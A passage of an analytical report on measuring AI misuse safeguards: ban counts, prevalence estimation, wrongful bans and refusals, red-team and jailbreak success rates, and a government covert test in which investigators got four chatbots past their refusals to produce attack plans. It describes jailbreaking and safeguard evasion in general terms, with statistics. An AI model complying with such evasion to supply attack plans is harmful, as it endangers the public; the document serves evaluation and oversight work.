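Few of the campaigns OpenAI had tracked rose above Category 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to the Russian operation behind a fake research centre in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators had released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government officially denied the claim.

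The same report covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) rates the articles Category 4 and the operation's batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement, Category 2.

These ratings are the closest either company regularly publishes to an outcome indicator. They can also be corrected. In 2024 OpenAI rated the Russian operation Stop News Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictitious and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites without permission. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

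Ratings have to rely on outside evidence like this because operators' own accounts are unreliable. Bot Mutiny recounts that the Russians in Latin America took credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with. Some effects, however, leave no public evidence. In another case, OpenAI rated only the public-facing part of an operation because it had too little evidence to judge the covert part, which included attempts to trick individuals.

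The scale measures how far content travels, not whether anyone believed it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the influence of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. An official denial is good evidence that a story spread, but the denial may also have persuaded most people that the story was false.

A rating is also weak evidence of how well the safeguard works. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. The ban took away a convenient way to write those reports, but it is hard to say how much it reduced the campaign's reach.

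A low rating is also ambiguous, because the provider may have acted early or the campaign may have been dull. Anthropic says it disrupted a network of about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, before the network could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's collection covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network had been running for at least eleven weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles. Most drew little response, but it isn't clear that the ban was the reason.

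### Totals of bans and reports

Regularly published totals avoid the problem of choosing which cases to report, because the company counts everything of a given type. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025 update) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, January 2026 update). It banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

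The eightfold rise in bans doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold, because not every ban is for misuse. Anthropic's reasons for a ban include creating an account from an unsupported location, repeated violations of its usage policy, and breaches of its terms of service. The published totals don't separate location bans from bans for misuse, so a student banned for signing up from an unsupported country to get help with chemistry homework counts the same as a scammer.

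Anthropic's description of the count has also changed. In August 2025 the company wrote that it might act against users who violated its usage policy. By January 2026 it also mentioned its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. The new wording may only describe more fully what the company was already counting, but a reader comparing the two periods can't tell.

Even if every ban were for misuse, the number of bans would not equal the number of misusers, because one person can use many accounts. According to Anthropic, a man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news for rural supporters of a political party rotated through 29 Claude accounts. If every misuser used that many, 1,000 bans would represent about 34 people. Ban counts can also miss people who use stolen access. The French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using other customers' API keys, the codes that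 let software use a paid account, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are more specific than bans. American law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation to a national clearing house, NCMEC, and both companies publish how many reports they send. Anthropic says it sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of these, software had matched an uploaded file's digital fingerprint to a list of known material. In another 2,018, a classifier (a program trained to sort content into categories) had found new material, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming or trafficking. Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254.

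Over the same six months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports, more than eight times as many. This ratio doesn't show how the two services compare in the amount of misuse or how well the companies detect it, because the services differ in size and in what they let people do. Claude, for example, did not generate images. OpenAI reports requests for such material as well as uploads. It also says that it may send several reports about one user or item, and that follow-up reports count towards the total.

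Comparing a company's figures with its own past figures is safer but still uncertain. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, reports can rise because a platform changes its automated moderation or its criteria for reporting. The total is good evidence of how much material reached the clearing house, but much weaker evidence of how much abuse there was on the service.

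### Why a ban count is ambiguous

Even if every ban were for misuse and every misuser had only one account, very different situations could produce the same number of bans, because that number depends on both how common misuse is and how much of it the provider detects.

| Misusing accounts | Detection rate | Accounts banned | Misusers left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
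| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 19,000 |

A provider could move from the top row to the bottom row over a year and still report the same number of bans. If it presented that number as a sign of steady enforcement, the number would be accurate, but almost five times as many misusers would be operating undetected.

Knowing either the detection rate or the number of misusers would settle which row applies. Outsiders can sometimes help estimate the detection rate. Anthropic first found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence. If outside investigators independently identified twenty operations that used a provider's model, and the provider had already banned five of them, its detection rate for such operations would be about 25 per cent. That estimate would be too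 high if the investigators and the provider tend to notice the same careless operators, which seems likely, but it would still be more informative than a ban count.

### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

Social media companies have faced the same ambiguity with deleted posts, and some of them now estimate prevalence directly. Meta takes a random sample of content views and has reviewers judge whether the content broke its rules. The share that did is an estimate for the whole platform, including what its filters missed. In late 2020 Facebook used this method to estimate that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech.

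Sampling views makes sense for a social network, because a hateful post that a million people see does more damage than one that nobody opens. An AI conversation usually has one viewer, and its harm depends on what that person does next. A scammer might send a fake bank warning from one conversation to five thousand people and throw away the draft from another. An AI provider therefore has to choose whether to sample conversations or accounts, and should report the severity of the misuse it finds as well as the number of cases.

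The sample is also harder to judge. Reviewers can generally recognise hate speech from the text alone, but the scammer's and the security agency's requests can look like ordinary business. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time would probably judge most of them harmless. Sampling accounts instead, and reviewing several weeks of activity in each, would catch more of them.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's regular transparency page gives a figure for how common misuse is. But OpenAI has shown that it can measure something comparably rare. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Those users are not misusing ChatGPT, but OpenAI had to find a small number of conversations among a great many, as it would to measure fraud.

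### When misuse is rare

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 conversations involve misuse. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each conversation would need more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to find about ten cases. The obvious solution is to have a classifier read the conversations instead.

If 10 of 100,000 conversations are misuse, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations will flag 9 real cases and about 100 harmless conversations. A provider that published the flagged share, about 109 in 100,000, as its prevalence of misuse would overstate misuse by a factor of about eleven.

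The provider can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier errs. Let p be the true prevalence, h the classifier's hit rate (0.9 here), a its false alarm rate (0.001), and q the share of conversations it flags. The flags come from misuse that it catches and harmless conversations that it gets wrong:

q = p × h + (1 − p) × a

Rearranging gives the correction:

p = (q − a) / (h − a)

With 109 flags in 100,000 conversations, q is 0.00109, and the formula gives 0.00009 / 0.899, or about 0.0001, which matches the correct rate of 10 in 100,000.

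The correction subtracts two numbers that are almost equal, so a small error in either changes the estimate a lot. If the real false alarm rate were 0.11 per cent and the provider still believed it was 0.10, it would get about 119 flags and estimate 21 cases instead of 10. If the real rate were 0.09 per cent, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

Chance alone causes errors of this size. If the provider sampled n conversations, measured the false alarm rate on m conversations that it knew to be harmless, and measured the hit rate on k known cases of misuse, the standard error of its estimate is approximately

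√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m + p² × h(1 − h)/k ] / (h − a)

The three terms under the square root come from the sample, the false alarm rate and the hit rate. With n at 100,000 and both error rates known perfectly, the standard error is about 12 cases per 100,000, so the 95 per cent range around the estimate of 10 runs from zero to about 33. If the provider also had to measure the false alarm rate, on another 100,000 conversations, the upper end would rise to about 41. With a range that wide, the provider can't tell whether misuse halved last year. Sampling many more conversations would shrink only the first term.

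A better method is to have people read all 109 flagged conversations, which takes about four hours. If they judge correctly, they find the 9 real cases, and dividing by the hit rate of 0.9 again gives an estimate of 10. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, and its 95 per cent range becomes much narrower, at roughly 5 to 19.

That leaves the hit rate, which the provider usually measures on misuse it already knows about, so the test leaves out scammers who have learned to avoid the classifier. If the true hit rate is 45 per cent, nine confirmed cases would mean 20 real ones, with 11 of them among the 99,891 conversations that nobody read. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of those conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one of the 11. The provider can improve the odds by reading more conversations where misuse is likelier, such as those from new accounts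 that send many similar messages, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. It would still be wise to publish the uncertainty range along with the estimate.

### Speed, return and severity

Because prevalence is so hard to estimate, better measures of effort would also be useful. One candidate is the time from an account's first misuse to its suspension. Unlike a ban count, this time directly affects how much a misuser can do before losing access.

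Recent cases suggest that how fast a provider must act depends on the type of misuse. Anthropic describes criminals from the ShinyHunters group who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Suspending their access within a day would have been too late for that victim, but it would have spared the organisations they attacked later, because they used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. For a fake news site that takes months to attract readers, even a week might be fast enough.

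The average time to suspension can mislead if it covers only the accounts that the provider caught. Suppose five careless misusers lose their accounts after one day and five careful ones last sixty days. The median is then about thirty days. If the provider stops catching the careful ones, the median falls to one day. A provider should therefore publish this figure with some estimate of its detection rate. It should also break the time into stages, because it needs better detection to shorten a delay before the first alert but may only need more staff to shorten one between alert and ban.

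It is also useful to know whether banned users come back. OpenAI banned the people behind Stop News in 2024 and again in 2025, when they were still writing for the same fake news sites. There were some signs that the first ban had an effect. They made far fewer images with OpenAI's models, and VIGINUM noted a drastic fall in their use of AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed them. But they had also begun making videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the use of several models as increasingly common among the actors the company disrupts.

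A provider could report the share of banned operators whom it finds again within, for example, six months. A low share could mean that the others gave up, but they might also have moved to a competitor or learned to hide. The amount that returning operators get done before they are banned again is easier to interpret. If an operator publishes 3,000 articles before the first ban and 40 before the second, the provider has probably made his work harder. To make this comparison, the provider has to count operators rather than bans, so the man in Bangladesh would count as one repeat offender instead of 29 bans.

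Severity matters because most bans are for minor violations. A provider could publish a log of, for example, its twenty most severe cases each quarter, ranked by a rule set in advance. Each entry would include the harm done, how the provider found the case, how long the misuse lasted and which safeguard should have stopped it. With a fixed rule, the provider couldn't drop an embarrassing case in favour of a novel one, as it can in today's threat reports.

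Anthropic's risk score could supply the ranking, but a log of severe cases should probably put actual harm first. The score adds its parts together, so an account with high potential for harm but no victims can rank close to one that has already hurt people. The log would still omit whatever the provider missed, and its cases would tend to become more severe as the service grew, since the worst twenty cases among a billion users will be worse than the worst twenty among a million. But a run of cases that outsiders found first would be a fairly clear sign of problems with the provider's detection.

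### Wrongful bans and privacy

A provider could improve nearly every figure discussed so far by banning more people on weaker evidence. It would catch more misusers, and catch them sooner, but it would also lock out more innocent customers, so it needs to measure wrongful bans as carefully as misuse.

Companies' figures on mistaken bans usually come from appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page by No AI Lockout that collects such figures, reports that the company overturned 1,700 bans from 52,000 appeals in the previous half-year, about one in thirty. The increase could mean either that bans became less accurate or that reviewers became more generous.

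The figures also don't show how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals, 0.4 per cent of the 11.4 million bans, are probably an undercount, because some wrongly banned people don't appeal or lose their appeals. If the success rate among people who appealed held for everyone, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong, but that is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

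*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud. The couple appealed, but received an automated rejection that ruled out another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. An AI customer could similarly lose her account if a criminal stole and misused her key.

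Meta responded that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations, and that its older tools had made the bans in question. Meta deserves credit for comparing both kinds of error, but the comparison is of little use without the underlying rates. A 13 per cent reduction could mean 87 wrongful bans instead of 100, or 87,000 instead of 100,000.

Random sampling works better for measuring wrongful bans than for measuring misuse, because wrongful bans are probably more common among bans than misuse is among conversations. A provider could take 1,000 bans at random and give them to reviewers who don't know whether the customer appealed. If the reviewers found 20 mistakes, the estimated share of wrongful bans would be 2 per cent, with a range of about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean between about 130,000 and 330,000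 wrongful ones. The provider should also break the result down by language and country, since a classifier trained on little Bengali may misjudge Bengali speakers more often.

Monitoring reduces privacy even for customers who keep their accounts. In the earlier example, reviewers of flagged conversations had to read about 100 harmless ones to confirm 9 cases of misuse, or about 11 for each case. Without the classifier, they would read about 10,000 harmless conversations for each case. Some of those would contain medical questions, marital problems or a journalist's notes. To check more thoroughly for misuse that its classifier misses, a provider has to read more of these conversations.

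A provider can use the same records to measure how much its monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. It could publish how many harmless conversations its staff read for each confirmed case, how long it keeps flagged conversations, and how many employees can open them. Retention matters because governments can demand stored data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. Many of these presumably concerned real crimes. But if a provider keeps a year of conversations to help it find an agency that is tracking dissidents, and the dissidents are also customers, a government can request their conversations too.

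## Tests that try to defeat the safeguards

A provider's enforcement figures cover only the misuse it noticed. A test avoids this problem because the testers make the forbidden requests themselves and know how many they made. If they try 200 times to get a fake bank message and succeed 30 times, the attack success rate is 15 per cent. But testers may be more skilled than real scammers or give up sooner, and they may count an answer as a success when a scammer would have no use for it.

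### Kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester sends every request to a model, counts the refusals, and compares that count with the next version's. Providers can tune their models to a list they have seen. Keeping the list secret avoids this problem, but the list still has to include the right requests.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in a leading misuse dataset. The questions were close to dangerous subjects, but answering them mostly broke no rule, so the dataset could not distinguish a good safeguard from a missing one. Other datasets do ask for forbidden information, but their questions are easy to answer. Relatively weak models that anyone can download also scored well on parts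 of one such dataset, so a leading chatbot's refusal to answer those questions would do little to hinder a misuser.

Brown and colleagues built a stricter set of questions. They had a model write 4,800 candidates and kept a question only if safety-trained models refused it, weak models usually got it wrong, and the strong models that were willing to answer all gave the same answer. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. With 50 questions, each answer changes the score by two percentage points.

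A red team is a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards. Unlike a fixed list of test prompts, they can read a refusal and try something else. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models to US and UK government researchers, who found weaknesses the companies had not known about. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. These findings are good evidence that the testing was useful, but they don't show how many weaknesses remain.

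A red team's results also depend on what the provider shares with it. Rozen and Godoy, reporting for Reuters, describe US government testers who receive both released and unreleased models, along with Anthropic's documentation of known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. Testers with that much help should find faults quickly, which is useful to a provider that plans to repair them, but their success rate will probably overstate what a scammer with a new account could manage.

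In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a way past its safeguards. This brings in far more people than a red team can, but most of those who fail never tell the company they tried, so it can't calculate a success rate. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong or the prize may be too small. A large, well-publicised prize that goes unclaimed for a year is some evidence that evasion is difficult, although a criminal with a working method might prefer not to report it.

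Software can generate attacks, and a second program can grade the answers. This makes thousands of attempts practical, but it leaves the judgement of what counts as harmful to a machine.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says its members test safeguards separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, but it can be hard to work out from them how the safeguards would perform together, as a customer would face them. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of forbidden requests, and a filter tested separately also blocks 90 per cent. Then 1 per cent of requests get past both if the two fail independently, but 10 per cent do if they fail on the same requests.

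Tests before release can find a fault before anyone exploits it. Tests after release, through an ordinary customer account, include safeguards that a test of the model alone leaves out, such as monitoring and bans. They also cover jailbreaks that people invented after release.

### From a requirement to a decision

The AI Security Institute includes tests in a five-step procedure. The provider first states a requirement, including which attackers the safeguards must stop. For the bank-message scammer, the requirement might be to prevent a person with a stolen card, no technical training and a week available from producing fraudulent messages in bulk. Without those details, a red team that defeated the safeguards after a month would not know whether they had passed.

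The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards meant to satisfy the requirement. The Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see all of them. The plan also affects what the tests should cover. If the provider relies on monitoring to catch two thousand near-identical messages, a test of whether the model refuses to write one message does not cover the main defence.

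In the third step, the provider gathers evidence from red teams, fixed datasets and automated attacks. The Institute considers it important that third parties collect some of this evidence or assess what the provider collected. In the fourth step, the provider sets a schedule for repeating the assessment as new jailbreaks appear.

In the last step, the provider decides whether the evidence and the schedule together justify claiming that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. The Institute recommends asking relevant outsiders to critique this justification and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

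Writing the requirement before testing is the most valuable part of the procedure, because a provider that tests first can word its requirement to fit the results. But the provider still writes the requirement, chooses the evidence and makes the decision. The procedure also has no common pass mark. Two providers could follow all five steps and both conclude that their safeguards suffice, even if one provider's safeguards let through ten times as many attacks as the other's. Objections from outside reviewers would help only if the reviewers saw enough of the evidence and the provider listened to them.

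Under the UN's human rights indicators, having such a procedure is a structural indicator, and carrying it out on time is a process indicator. Test results are closer to outcomes than either, but they only show what happened when testers tried to defeat the safeguards. Good results in a red-team exercise don't by themselves mean that people outside it are safe from harms such as losing their savings.

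### Who attacks, and how often

Attack success rate is the most common measure, and it depends heavily on the attacker. When Brown and colleagues put their biology questions to GPT-5 directly, it mostly refused, and it gave the right answer 1.3 per cent of the time. They then tried six methods of attack, with at most twelve queries to the model for each question. Success rates ranged from 1.3 per cent for the least effective method to 50.6 per cent for the most effective. The questions were multiple choice, so a few of these successes may have been lucky guesses, but guessing doesn't explain the range. A provider that published only the result for direct questions would be covering only misusers who ask once and give up when refused.

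The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds and each attempt is independent of the others. A user who tries once has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, but one who tries a hundred times has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If monitoring leads the provider to ban the user after twenty attempts, the chance of success falls to about 18 per cent. The ban does not change how often the model refuses, so the success rate per attempt would not show the improvement. A provider should therefore also report the share of attackers who succeed before losing access. To measure this, it would have to test with real accounts and count a tester who opens a new account after a ban as the same attacker.

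### When an answer counts as harmful

Tests also need a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) sent 225 automatically generated attacks to each of two models that have since been superseded, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer system. Claude scored how fully GPT-4o's answers complied, and GPT-4o scored Claude's. By this measure, 60.9 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, and 40 per cent of those on Claude.

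One of the researchers then read all 227 answers that the judges had scored as successes, and counted an answer as harmful only if it gave concrete steps that someone could carry out. The effective harm rate, the researchers' term for the proportion of all attacks that produce such an answer, was 45.8 per cent (103 of 225) for GPT-4o and zero for Claude. When judging, GPT-4o had often scored Claude's answers as successes because they followed the format the attack asked for, even though they refused to supply the content.

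As a check, Riegler and colleagues had three automated graders apply a published scoring rubric to the answers.

| How the answers were graded | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge of compliance | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| One researcher's reading (effective harm rate) | 45.8% | 0% |
| Rubric, first automated grader | 42.7% | 11.6% |
| Rubric, second automated grader | 44.0% | 4.9% |
| Rubric, Anthropic's model as grader | 13.6% | 1.9% |

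The last row is not fully comparable with the others because the Anthropic grader's content filter stopped it from scoring 51 answers. GPT-4o gave 41 of these, mostly about explosives, so the row probably leaves out some of the worst answers.

GPT-4o was easier to misuse than Claude by every method, so the ranking of the two models under these attacks seems reliable. How easily Claude can be misused is much less certain. The three graders applied the same rubric to nearly the same answers, yet the highest result is six times the lowest. A buyer who accepted no model above 5 per cent would approve Claude based on two graders' results and reject it based on the third's. A buyer who used the AI judge and a limit of 30 per cent would reject both models without learning how much they differed.

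The spread has at least two causes. The graders disagree about individual answers, which is a problem of reliability. They also apply a different standard from the researcher's, since the rubric gives credit for partial compliance and the researcher required usable steps. This is a question of construct validity, because it concerns what the number should represent. An incomplete set of instructions may be worthless to a beginner but could give an expert the one step he is missing. A single standard for "harmful" can't suit both, which is another reason to specify the attacker in advance.

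The effective harm rate is nevertheless a clear improvement on the AI judge's 40 per cent, which counted refusals as failures. Riegler and colleagues cite other research in which AI judges still marked most answers as successful attacks when the answers had lost their factual content and kept only a malicious tone. In their own experiment, the judged success rate against Claude rose from 6.7 to 46.7 per cent as the software adjusted its attacks, but no answer was usable, so the software seems to have become better at getting answers that the judge would mark as successful.

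Claude's rate of zero is also somewhat uncertain. One person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check how often a second reader would have agreed. The researcher also skipped answers that the judge had scored low, so Riegler and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The measure would be much stronger with a published definition, at least two readers who don't know which model wrote each answer, and a figure for how often those readers agreed. The zero also applies only to the attacks that this software produced, and a skilled person might have done better.

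### How serious the answer was

In a success rate, a jailbreak that produces a phishing email counts as much as one that produces instructions for a bomb. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that would separate minor ones from serious ones. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, the scale runs from 0 to 4 and takes into account how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expert help.

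A dispute in June 2026 showed why such a scale would be useful. Even if both sides agreed that a jailbreak worked, they had no shared way to settle whether it mattered. The US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that a jailbreak had prompted the order, but argued that the software flaws involved were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

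Comparing a jailbreak with public tools is a reasonable way to judge how much a misuser gains. But it means that a company's score can improve when a rival releases a model with no safeguards, even if the company has done nothing. A provider could publish the severity of what testers obtained both with and without the comparison, so readers can tell whether its safeguards improved or more harmful help became publicly available. It would also help if someone other than the companies controlled the scale. Riegler and colleagues consider it an open question whether Anthropic's draft will become a standard independent of any vendor.

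### How much evasion costs

If determined people can eventually defeat every safeguard, measuring how long they need is more useful than measuring whether they succeed. Evasion cost is the time or money a user must spend to get past the safeguards. Unlike a success rate, it can distinguish a safeguard that takes ten minutes to defeat from one that takes a week. Estimating how much harm that delay prevents also requires knowing how many people it deters.

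The time needed to evade safeguards is easy to miscalculate because some testers never succeed. Suppose ten red-teamers have twenty hours each. Six get through, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 18 hours, and four don't. The median among those who succeeded is 6.5 hours. But the other four would each have needed more than twenty hours, and including them raises the median to 15 hours. A provider that reported only the successes would make its safeguards look weaker than they were, and the error would grow as the safeguards improved.

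The result should also state how skilled the testers were. A jailbreak that an expert who has read the provider's internal documents finds in ten hours might take a scammer months, or the scammer might give up. But if the first person to find a jailbreak posts it on a forum, it may take that person a week and the next thousand people only a minute each. Getting past the safeguards then stays easy until the provider fixes the fault. It would therefore make sense to publish both how long experts took to find a new way past the safeguards and how long the provider took to close it.

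### Wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero and an infinite evasion cost, but it would be useless. Any test of safeguards therefore also needs harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a bank employee's request for a sample fraud message to use in staff training, or a nurse's question about a lethal dose. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of these requests that the safeguards block.

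The share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks depends on the choice of requests as much as the attack success rate depends on the choice of attacks. Few safeguards will block recipe requests, so a provider can get a rate close to zero by filling its test with them. A test made up entirely of borderline requests will make the service look far more obstructive than most customers find it. Borderline requests are better for comparing two versions of a filter, while a random sample of real requests is better for estimating how many customers the filter affects.

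Small differences in the rate of wrongly blocked requests matter because harmless requests are so common. In ten million conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest would stop 900 cases of misuse and about 10,000 harmless conversations. A stricter filter that catches 99 per cent and wrongly blocks 1 per cent would stop 90 more cases of misuse and about 90,000 more harmless conversations.

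| | Misuse blocked | Misuse let through | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 900 | 100 | about 10,000 |
| Strict filter | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 |

The strict filter lets through a tenth as much misuse, so it would look good in a list of attack success rates. But for each additional case of misuse it blocks, it wrongly refuses about 1,000 more legitimate requests. That tradeoff could be acceptable for bomb instructions but not for rude poems, so the provider should publish both error rates for each kind of misuse instead of a single pair for the whole service.

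What happens to the person after the refusal also matters. The bank employee may rephrase her question and get an answer thirty seconds later. A domestic violence counsellor who asks how abusers hide tracking software and gets an account warning may stop asking. As with wrongful bans, the provider should break the rate down by language and country.

### The covert test of four chatbots

Most red teams work with the provider's knowledge. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested the four most-used services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, gives the results. GAO randomly assigned each service to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid meant to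 cause economic harm. It tested each service once and did not reveal which result belonged to which company.

All four services supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than twelve hours. Every service also at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards every time, using what GAO calls common techniques.

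According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with prompts that others had published. These failed on all four services, so the investigators improvised. They had agreed in advance to stop when a service gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. They started with free accounts and later paid for some subscriptions to get higher usage limits.

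GAO checked the answers more carefully than most tests do. Its staff consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the places the services suggested. They did not build anything and could not verify every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan with the information provided, which leaves open whether an attack would succeed. The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions one with roads in the wrong place.

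The companies replied in letters that GAO published. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models, and said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four said their products had improved since the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

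That assumption is sensible, but in this test the layers that worked acted too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. In a real case, a suspension might still have helped the police or prevented a second plan, but the user would already have had the first.

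OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is under 1 per cent of the responses, but ChatGPT still failed the only test it was given. Brown and colleagues argue that measures taken request by request can miss harm that a user spreads over many requests.

One company, which FedScoop does not name, told GAO that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were benign, a third were refusals, and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted. His reply is convincing, since the safeguards are meant to prevent that, but the company's figures still have some value. They suggest that the safeguards made the information harder to get, which adds to the effort needed to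 evade them.

### What four cases prove

GAO's test proves that the safeguards on all four services could fail, and one success is enough to refute a claim that a service's safeguards prevent this kind of misuse. The test took some subscription fees and less than twelve hours' work, which is within reach of almost anyone. A more experienced person might have been quicker. But GAO's investigators, who posed as novices, do this sort of work for a living, so real novices might have taken longer. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

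The result is less informative about how often such attempts succeed. If GAO's four tests were a random sample of those that similar investigators might run, and each had a 47 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four successes out of four are therefore barely compatible with safeguards that stop about half of such attempts. Because GAO used only two scenarios and tested each service once, the result also can't show which company has better safeguards, or how well any of them would prevent fraud or political surveillance.

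The test also cannot show how many people try to defeat the safeguards. Someone planning a real attack might worry that the provider would read the conversation and call the police. A safeguard that deters such a person has worked, but the test cannot measure this effect because the government investigators ran no risk of arrest.

The four cases don't show that anyone was harmed. GAO notes that the information was not new, but that the services assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This speed could make an attack more likely, but GAO did not measure whether it does.

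### What no failures would prove

Since all four companies say that their products have improved, GAO could repeat the test. If the investigators failed on all four services, that would be only weak evidence for the companies' claim.

Suppose that a tester has a probability p of getting past the safeguards in each of n independent trials. The probability of no successes at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest p that remains reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

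p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 random trials produce no failure of the safeguards, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. The upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent after 3,000 such trials, but is 53 per cent after only four.

The rule applies only if the trials are a random sample of the attempts that the provider is worried about. Three hundred versions of one jailbreak count as little more than one trial, because a filter that detects one version will probably detect most of the others. A sample of last year's jailbreaks also doesn't represent next year's. None of Riegler and colleagues' 225 attacks on Claude succeeded, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 1.3 per cent if the attacks had been random and independent. But the software built later attacks on earlier ones, so the real limit is unknown.

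Clean trials also take a lot of time when people run them. Under GAO's stopping rule, an investigator who never succeeds spends the full 24 working hours on a test. Three hundred such tests would take 7,200 hours, or about four years for one person working full time, and 3,000 would take about forty years. Software can make that many attempts in far less time, but the value of a clean result would then depend on whether the software was as inventive as a determined person and whether the grader could recognise a harmful answer.

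## Estimating how much harm safeguards prevent

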